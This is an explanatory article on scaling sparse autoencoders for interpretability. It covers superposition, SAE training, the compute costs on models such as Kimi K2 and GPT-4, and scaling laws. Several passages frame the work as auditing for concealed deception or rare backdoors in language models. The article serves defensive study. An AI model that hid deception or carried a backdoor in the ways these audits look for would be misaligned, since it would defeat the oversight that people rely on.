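# Scaling sparse autoencoders to frontier models: what more compute would buy for AI safety

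## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that compute limits them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. Ideally each part stands for one concept, such as a particular bridge, a bug in a piece of code, or flattery. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to take a neural network apart and explain how it arrives at its output. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a language model with a single layer. Within a year Anthropic had scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI had done the same with GPT-4. This matters for AI safety because someone who can read a model's internal concepts might catch deception that its output conceals.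 The Claude 3 Sonnet work also produced a discouraging estimate of how much compute it would take to find all of a model's concepts.

### From tokens to activations

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information from the lists of earlier tokens into the current token's list. The MLP block processes each token's list separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the current token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

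Each block computes something from the list and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the list is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is the list the model computes for one token at one point inside the network, such as the residual stream after the twentieth layer. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 activations at each layer.

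An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 blocks have added their output to the stream, so the total number of neurons contributing to it is about 100 times its number of dimensions.

In theory, there is no reason for the seventeenth number in the list to always mean one thing. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that single coordinates do have some special significance in practice, and tentatively attributed this to a detail of Adam, the standard training algorithm. Still, most researchers look for concepts in directions, meaning fixed proportions among all the numbers. A feature is a concept that researchers think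 a model represents, usually as a direction of this kind.

Researchers in the field know that this definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions of a feature in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any.

### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

Neurons inside an MLP block don't reliably correspond to single concepts either, although they look like better candidates than coordinates of the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

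The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but allowing a little overlap makes room for far more. The overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. This tradeoff is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

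Elhage and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than two. In a larger network, with twenty features and five dimensions, the additional features first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complex geometric arrangements. They said it was unclear how far these results, from toy networks trained on synthetic data, carry over to real networks.

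Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but gave up because a neuron that responds to several features can predict better than one that responds to a single feature. Suppose four mutually exclusive, equally common features A, B, C and D each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that either fires or does not. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. The remaining option is to train the model as usual and separate the features in its activations afterwards.

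### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

Sparsity makes untangling feasible, even though it means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a much shorter list of numbers. If only a few features are active at a time, one can search for a set of directions such that each activation is a weighted sum of a handful of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared at about the same time as the Anthropic work, makes this argument and identifies the task with sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in mathematics. Stronger algorithms exist for that problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the model itself cannot use.

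An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of mostly zero strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder is

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the decoder is

$$\hat{x} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_F d_F + c$$

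Here *x* is the activation, a list of *D* numbers rescaled so that its squared length averages *D*. *F* is the number of units in the SAE, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of unit *i* on this activation. The list *e<sub>i</sub>* holds the encoder weights of unit *i*, and *b<sub>i</sub>* is its bias, a constant that shifts the result. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder vector *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction that unit *i* contributes to the reconstruction *x̂*, and *c* is a constant offset.

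Each of the *F* units is called a latent, the full set is the dictionary, and *F* is the dictionary's width. Anthropic's papers also call the units "features", but a feature is something in the language model, and a latent in the SAE might not correspond to one.

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the loss

$$\text{loss} = \text{mean}\left[\,|x-\hat{x}|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1|d_1| + f_2|d_2| + \dots + f_F|d_F|)\right]$$

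where the mean runs over the training activations and the upright bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Multiplying each strength by the length of the latent's decoder vector closes a loophole: without that factor, training could make every strength tiny and every decoder vector huge, and escape the penalty with no change in the reconstruction.

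In a made-up example, the residual stream has four numbers and the dictionary has eight latents. Latent 1 stands for bridges and latent 5 for French text. On one token of a French guidebook, the model represents "bridge" at strength 3 and "French" at strength 2, so the activation is 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (4, 1, 1, 1). The encoder uses each latent's own direction as its weights, with a bias of −1.5 for every latent, and the decoder's offset is zero.

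| Latent | Direction | Product with (4, 1, 1, 1) | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bridge) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (French) | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 7 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1.5 | 0 |

The values of 1 and 1.5 in the third column are interference, and the bias removes them, leaving two of the eight latents active. The decoder returns 2.5 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 2 × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (3.5, 1, 1, 1), which differs from the original by 0.5 in one coordinate.

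With λ at 0.2, the loss on this activation is 0.25 for the error plus 0.2 × 4.5 for the penalty, or 1.15. Latents 1 to 4 together could rebuild the activation perfectly, with strengths 4, 1, 1 and 1, but the penalty would bring their loss to 1.4. The shorter and more meaningful recipe therefore has the lower loss. Using the true strengths, 3 and 2, would reduce the loss to 1.0. Strengths of 2.95 and 1.95 would reduce it further, to 0.9875, even though they are less accurate.

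The L1 penalty pushes weak latents to zero by penalizing total latent strength, but it also makes strong latents too small, a defect called shrinkage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest latents on each activation, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold, sets it to zero below that threshold and leaves it unchanged above. The penalty it uses is the same for every active latent, regardless of strength.

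Any SAE can have dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens; by that test, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in their largest dictionary were alive. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the compute used on it is wasted. To address this, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing poorly.

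### What Anthropic claimed in 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on one layer in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. In the paper's limitations section, they wrote that they did not believe they had found anywhere near all the features, even in that layer, and that they were quite likely orders of magnitude short. They thought that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model had taken. They called this untenable and said that the field had to find significantly more efficient algorithms.

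This is an informed guess, and Anthropic presents it as one. The company had no estimate of how many features there are, did not know how it would recognise a complete set, and questioned whether "all the features" was the right way to think about it. Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because Anthropic did not publish the size of the model. They can still separate the quantities that determine how much compute is needed, which are the width of the dictionary, the amount of data and the number of layers.

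The argument for very wide sparse autoencoders is that they can capture rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency in the training text passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. By that rule, an autoencoder would need roughly a billion living latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error.

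A wider SAE needs more training data, so compute grows faster than width. For activations of a given size, the compute for training an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If each feature must appear in the training data some fixed number of times for the SAE to learn it, as Templeton and colleagues suggest, then the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the compute with the square of that number. An SAE ten times as wide would need 100 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65. At that rate, an SAE ten times as wide needs about 45 times as much compute. They add that this trend must break eventually, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would otherwise fall towards zero.

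Producing the activations also takes compute, since each one requires running the language model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds that producing activations from Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, takes up most of the time, and training its own variant of SAE on them takes less. Training's share should grow as dictionaries widen, because the compute needed to run the language model doesn't depend on the number of latents.

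The data requirement is probably the weakest part of the claim. Training can reuse stored activations, so *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats the number of distinct activations and the total number of presentations as separate variables. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, with budgets from 5 million tokens up to a reference of 500 million, and concluded that many purposes need far less data than researchers usually use. Finding the same features each time is an exception. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the share of features that strictly matched one to one was 2% at 5 million tokens and only 29% at 50 million. These results give little reason to think the smaller budgets would suffice for a full inventory of features, which is what the 2024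 claim concerns.

Training a dictionary for each of GPT-3's 96 layers would take 96 times the compute of training one, although a single run of the language model produces the activations for all 96 layers. A model may also spread one feature over several layers, so a dictionary trained on one of them captures only part of it. Templeton and colleagues considered this a fundamental problem and did not know how to solve it. They suggested two ways to reduce compute, a mixture-of-experts design (in which only part of the SAE runs on each activation) and methods that learn rare features from fewer examples, but these address the dictionary's width and the data it needs rather than the problem with layers.

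Whether safety researchers are short of compute is disputed, but they could use more of it in several ways. Wider dictionaries might capture the rare concepts an auditor would most like to find, such as a backdoor triggered by one unusual phrase. Dictionaries at every layer would let researchers follow a computation from the prompt to the answer. Researchers could also change active latents one at a time and rerun the model to see what each one does. With up to 300 latents active on a typical token, as in the Sonnet dictionaries, a single 1,000-token text could require 300,000 reruns. Finally, they could repeat the whole analysis on copies of a model saved during training to see when a worrying feature first appears, which would take more compute with each copy.

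## What it costs to collect activations and train a dictionary

Building a single dictionary for a single layer requires running the language model to produce activations, storing and shuffling them, training the dictionary, and holding its weights in memory during training. For a million latents on a trillion-parameter model, this takes about 0.01% of the compute used to train the model. But the compute rises steeply with the dictionary's width, and at the widths Anthropic had in mind it can exceed the compute used to train the model.

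### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of real numbers. A language model uses most of its FLOPs to multiply activations by matrices of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. Attention blocks use additional FLOPs to compare tokens with each other, especially in long texts.

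Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Only the active parameters count here, meaning those a given token passes through. With *A* active parameters and *T* tokens,

$$\text{running the model} \approx 2AT$$

Stopping at the layer under study would save part of this, since later layers have no effect on its activations.

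A dictionary of *F* latents, for activations of *D* numbers, has 2*FD* weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use the standard estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per training example, which gives

$$\text{training the dictionary} \approx 12FDT$$

The 12 comes from six matrix operations of 2*FD* FLOP each. One computes the latents from the activation, and another rebuilds the activation from the latents. The other four compute gradients, which the training algorithm uses to reduce the reconstruction error. These gradients are for the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the strengths of the latents, and an offset that some SAEs subtract from the activation before encoding it.

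Most of this arithmetic is multiplication by zero. A dictionary might have 32 active latents out of a million, so the decoder needs only 32 directions. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, small programs for the GPU (the chip that does most AI computation) that skip inactive latents. With these, the decoder and most of the gradients take almost no compute. To compute the offset's gradient, they sum over the batch of tokens first, then multiply by the encoder weights once instead of once per token.

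Every step except computing the latents could be shortened. Finding the 32 largest latents still requires computing all one million, which leaves 2*FD* of the original 12*FD* FLOP per token and reduces compute by up to a factor of six.

Memory is a separate constraint. Training with the Adam algorithm requires storing four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which take 16 bytes at 32-bit precision. A dictionary with a million latents, trained on activations of 7,168 numbers, has 14.3 billion weights and needs about 230 GB, nearly three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. The encoder's raw output adds one number per latent for every token in the batch, and Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens in most experiments. To train their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, they split the work 512 ways and added a round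 of communication to find which latents had the largest activations overall.

### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

The interpretability company Goodfire trained an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. According to *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire collected activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. This would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed. The finished pipeline processes 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs, so ten nodes need six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, or roughly $1,000 to $1,500 at an assumed $2 to $3 per GPU-hour.

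Most of the speed comes from SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a model efficiently for many users at once). Goodfire modified it to copy out activations as the model runs.

An inference server first processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). Decode is much slower per token because the GPUs spend their time fetching data from memory instead of calculating. Goodfire avoided decode by preparing all the text in advance. This works even for text the model generates itself, because one can save its answers and then feed them back in as prompts.

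The model is too large for one GPU, so it runs on eight using tensor parallelism, where each GPU holds a slice of the weights and computes part of every result. Copying activations from all eight would produce either eight fragments or eight duplicates, depending on when they were copied. Goodfire copied them just after a layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream. The GPUs have combined their partial results by then, so Goodfire didn't have to write code to reassemble them.

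At 14,000 tokens per second, each node produces about 200 MB of activations per second. If the model had to wait while the node wrote these to disk, the speed would collapse. Goodfire's solution was to capture them asynchronously, in three steps:

1. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast, and the model carries on.
2. A separate process on the node's ordinary processor waits for that copy to finish and moves the data into main memory.
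3. Another process compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The last process also has to match each activation to its source text. SGLang packs tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so activations from one document can arrive in pieces, mixed with those from others. Goodfire attaches a small record to each batch so the process can restore the original order.

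The 3 billion activations took up about 33 TB after compression. Uncompressed, at two bytes per number, they would have taken 43 TB.

### What a million latents would cost

The formulas use three figures from the model's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025). The residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, 32.6 billion of the 1.04 trillion parameters are active on each token, and pretraining used 15.5 trillion tokens. The report describes the original K2, but NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* (2025) says the Thinking version was built from K2's base model, and the model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gives the same dimension. Goodfire doesn't state the width of its dictionary, so the table assumes a million latents and one pass over the 3 billion activations.

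| Cost | Formula | Per token | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 2*A* | 65 billion FLOP | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Training the dictionary, dense | 12*FD* | 86 billion FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Training the dictionary, sparse kernels | 2*FD* | 14 billion FLOP | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Storage, uncompressed | 2*D* bytes | 14 KB | 43 TB |
| Memory for weights | 32*FD* bytes | – | 230 GB |

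At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Collecting the activations and training the dictionary would add 0.008% to that with sparse kernels, or 0.015% without. Dictionary training would take about 105 GPU-hours with sparse kernels and 630 without, if it ran at the same speed per GPU as Goodfire's activation collection. The 105-hour estimate is probably too low, since sparse operations tend to use a GPU less efficiently.

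Running the model takes more compute than training the dictionary until the dictionary reaches about 4.5 million latents with sparse kernels, or 760,000 without them. These thresholds depend on the model. The newer Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and the same 7,168 numbers in its residual stream, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Each activation from it therefore takes about three times as much compute to produce, while training a dictionary of a given width takes the same amount.

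Most SAE research happens on a far smaller scale. Training six SAEs with 16,000 latents each on Gemma-2-2B activations from 200 million tokens costs about one dollar in compute, including producing the activations. Goodfire used 15 times as many tokens with K2, which has about 16 times as many active parameters as Gemma-2-2B, so running the model took about 245 times as much compute. Researchers can test a new SAE idea many times on a small model, but checking whether it still works on a large one is expensive.

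Width makes the 2024 claim plausible. Three billion tokens for a million latents is 3,000 tokens per latent. Gao and colleagues used a similar ratio, 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, and even then they ran out of compute before that dictionary had converged. If the ratio stays at 3,000, training a dictionary for a single layer would take as much compute as all of K2's pretraining at about 265 million latents, even with sparse kernels. The same compute divided among all 61 layers would train a dictionary of about 34 million latents for each layer. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was that wide, and Anthropic thought it was probably far too narrow even for one layer.

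Gao and colleagues measured slower growth in tokens on GPT-4, which would raise these figures to about 870 million latents for one layer, or 72 million for each of 61 layers.

### Shuffling and reusing activations

Activations from neighbouring tokens are similar, so training on them in their original order would give the SAE long runs of similar examples. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) explains that shuffling the activations stops an SAE from learning patterns that come only from the order of the data.

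Shuffling activations is easy when they fit in one machine's memory. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic had 100 billion activations of 1 KB each, or 100 TB in total. Its first method divided the shuffled output among many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset to find its share. The shuffle took hours at first and later took days.

In the replacement, each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it and distributes it among, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together contain a random hundredth of the dataset, which a later job can shuffle separately. If that hundredth is still too big for memory, the procedure repeats. With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 files, two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle a petabyte, so Goodfire's 33 TB would need three. Anthropic wrote that it stopped thinking about shuffling after this change.

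Reusing activations reduces storage and the time spent running the model. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* tested the limits of reuse on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Each run trained an SAE on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. The number of unique activations ranged from that total down to 1/128 of it, where training went over the same set 128 times. With four dictionary widths, this made 96 runs.

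The main measure was explained variance, the share of the variation in fresh activations that the dictionary reproduces. It rose quickly with set size at first, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best result, for runs with 1.28 billion presentations.

| Latents | Unique activations | Passes over them | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 64 | 0.653 |
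| 32,000 | 40 million | 32 | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 16 | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 8 | 0.720 |

Across all budgets and widths, storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64. For the narrowest dictionary in the table, it fell from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB. But each doubling of width also doubled the number of unique activations needed, so the savings are smallest for wide dictionaries, where they matter most.

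Extending the trend to a million latents gives about 1.3 billion unique activations. On K2, with 3 billion presentations and sparse kernels, reuse would then cut total computation roughly in half. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, to a dictionary eight times wider than any tested and to a much larger model. The experiment also used only one training run per setting and did not measure running time. At 640 million presentations, a stricter tolerance of 0.0025 cut the saving for the widest dictionary from eightfold to fourfold.

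For safety work, the bigger worry is that explained variance depends mostly on common features. Repeating a set of activations can't add a concept that is missing from it. If a concept appears at random, on average once in 100 million tokens, a set of 20 million tokens has an 82% chance of missing it, and a set of 160 million still has a 20% chance. In 1.28 billion fresh tokens, it would appear about 13 times on average. Missing the concept would barely change the explained variance, and the study's other measures, such as how well a language model can describe the latents, don't test for concepts this rare. This rule is therefore a risky way to choose the amount of data when looking for a rare backdoor.

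### Cheaper dictionaries

Preventing dead latents is probably the simplest way to save compute. Most latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, so it used almost three times as much compute per useful latent as it might have. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. The extra term increased computation by about 10%, and only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead.

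The Switch SAE of Mudide and colleagues reduces the encoder's compute, which sparse kernels leave unchanged. It divides the dictionary into *N* smaller SAEs, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each activation to one of them. Only that expert runs, so the compute per token falls from 12*FD* to about 12*FD*/*N*. The training loss penalises uneven use of the experts because the router might otherwise send nearly all activations to a few of them.

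On GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, Switch SAEs often matched the reconstruction error of a TopK SAE with about a tenth of the compute. They needed more latents to do so, because at equal width they reconstructed activations less well. One reason is that a concept found in activations that go to different experts needs a separate copy in each expert. Between 5% and 10% of Switch SAE latents had a near-duplicate in the same dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs.

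The loss in quality depended heavily on where the activations came from. For the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an eight-expert Switch SAE explained 95.5% of the variance, compared with 96.1% for a TopK SAE of the same width. The gap was much wider for the MLP output of GPT-2's second layer. Mudide and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, relative to zeroing the activations. The score was 89% with TopK and 70% with Switch. They did not test whether duplicates interfere with steering a model or tracing its computations, though they thought it possible. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes another multi-expert SAE, meant to make the experts more diverse and specialised.

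On K2 with a million latents, a Switch SAE would save little computation, because sparse kernels already reduce dictionary training to 18% of the total and the rest is running the model. At 34 million latents, dictionary training would be 88% of the total, so the Switch SAE's routing could make a large difference. But if the data has to grow in proportion to the dictionary's width, cutting the computation for dictionary training tenfold only allows a dictionary about three times as wide.

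Reusing an existing dictionary would avoid much of the cost. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the language model to an existing SAE by training a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. Its experiments used SAEs trained on 2 billion tokens for Gemma-2-2B and 4 billion for Llama-3.2-1B. The drawback for a safety audit is that the adapted model differs slightly from the one people use, so a problem in one might not show up in the other.

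## What a larger dictionary captures

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately and has latents for rarer concepts, but both gains require large increases in scale. In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4, ten times the compute removed only about 18% of the error that compute could remove. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, finding concepts ten times rarer took about ten times as many alive latents.

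### The two large experiments of 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries of different widths on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. Companies don't have to publish such work, so outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has trained a wider dictionary since.

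| Language model | Latents | Dead | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary was half as wide as Anthropic's widest but had more living latents. Anthropic's widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as its narrowest, but only about 11 times as many living ones.

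The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with their dictionary's reconstruction in place of the residual stream at the chosen layer. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary scores much better, at 98.2%, when measured relative to zeroing the activations, as Mudide and colleagues measured their Switch SAEs. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well, which is why Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into compute. The 10% figure should worry an auditor because the reconstruction lacks some of what GPT-4 gained from the other 90% of its training, probably including rare knowledge.

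"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained its autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, and suggested this might be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. A plan to mislead someone over a long conversation wouldn't fit in 64 tokens, and a larger dictionary wouldn't change that.

Some of the extra latents in a wide dictionary divide a concept the narrower dictionary already had, which is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their 1-million-latent dictionary, two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34-million dictionary. Other extra latents stand for concepts that the narrower dictionary seems to lack. The two wider dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes near the San Francisco ones, but none of the closest latents in the 1-million dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.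 An auditor mostly wants the new concepts, but some of the extra compute goes to splitting.

### How error falls with compute

Gao and colleagues trained many dictionaries on GPT-4 activations with different compute budgets, and fitted a curve to the lowest error they reached at each budget:

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

*C* is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0.25 means a quarter of the variance is left unexplained. In this fit, an error of 0.09 would remain no matter how much compute was used. The rest, the reducible error, shrinks very slowly as compute increases.

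| *C* | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 10⁻³ (extrapolated) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 1 (extrapolated) | 0.06 | 0.15 |

Multiplying compute by 10 cuts the reducible error by about 18% (10<sup>−0.084</sup> ≈ 0.82). Halving the reducible error takes about 3,800 times the compute (2<sup>1/0.084</sup>).

The measurements used between roughly a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Halving the reducible error that remains at the top of that range would take about 4% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, more than three orders of magnitude beyond the data. The last row of the table is five orders of magnitude beyond the data, a larger span than the range the curve was fitted on. The smallest dictionaries already deviated from the trend, so the last row is only a rough guide.

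Templeton and colleagues also found that training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, though some of their plots omit the units. In their experiments, the best width grew slightly faster with compute than the best number of training steps.

A separate set of GPT-4 experiments looked at width directly. Here Gao and colleagues trained each dictionary until it stopped improving, and varied both the width *F* and the number *k* of latents active on each token. In their fit, the reducible error is proportional to

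$$F^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)}$$

when *k* is fixed. With 32 active latents the exponent is −0.16, so a dictionary ten times as wide has 31% less reducible error. With 128 active latents, the same increase in width removes 40%. Wider dictionaries are therefore more useful when more latents can be active at once, but then a person has more latents to read on every token. The fit also breaks down when *k* gets close to the number of dimensions in the residual stream. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 18% for compute, because the two fits have different floors.

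Lower error doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. With enough latents, a dictionary could have a separate one for every activation it might be given. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths "arguably unprincipled" because a wider dictionary can get a lower error more easily.

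They therefore tried other tests. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. They also ablated latents one at a time and checked whether each ablation affected only a few of the model's possible next tokens. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better on both tests. These results are better evidence for width than the error curve is, although the classification test only covers concepts the researchers thought of in advance. In the 16-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary, latents that did well on the classification tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training, so a wide dictionary trained on too little data might never develop them.

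### Why larger models need wider dictionaries

Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error and gained less from each additional latent. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* reports a similar result for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Dictionaries with 32,000 latents left 20% of the variance unexplained on the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 26% on the model with 8 billion.

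Neither experiment identifies the cause. The simplest explanation is that a larger model represents more concepts, and Gao and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to need many features because it can do so many different things. A larger model's residual stream also has more dimensions, so it can fit more concepts in superposition.

A larger model may also represent more concepts at once. At the word "bridge" in a guidebook, a small model might represent little more than the bridge and the sentence's grammar, while a large one might also represent the city, the guidebook's style and what the reader is likely to ask next. A dictionary limited to 32 active latents would have to leave some of these out.

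The two explanations call for different remedies. If larger models represent more concepts in total, the dictionary needs more latents, and compute grows with their number. If larger models represent more concepts at once, allowing more active latents would help, which takes little extra compute with sparse kernels. Both explanations are probably partly true. In either case, a dictionary wide enough for GPT-4 may be too narrow for its successors.

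### The frequency rule

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their 34-million-latent dictionary, so the dictionary lacked latents for some of the information the model had learned.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" searched for a concept's latents by giving Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations specifically identified the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists wouldn't count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely would.

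*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested which concepts get latents among chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. It used concepts with unambiguous one-word names, so that counting the word in a sample of text would give an estimate of how common the concept was. The counts are imperfect because some names still have other meanings. For example, "lead" is more often a verb than a metal.

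Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't. This experiment is the source of the rule that a concept has an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency is about one divided by the number of living latents. For the 34-million-latent dictionary, that frequency was a little below one appearance in 12 million tokens. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of living latents made the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincide.

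Templeton and colleagues speculate that this could come from Zipf's law. In many collections, including the words of a language, the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as common as the most common one. If concepts follow the same pattern and a dictionary's latents represent the most common ones, a dictionary with ten times as many living latents would capture concepts ten times rarer.

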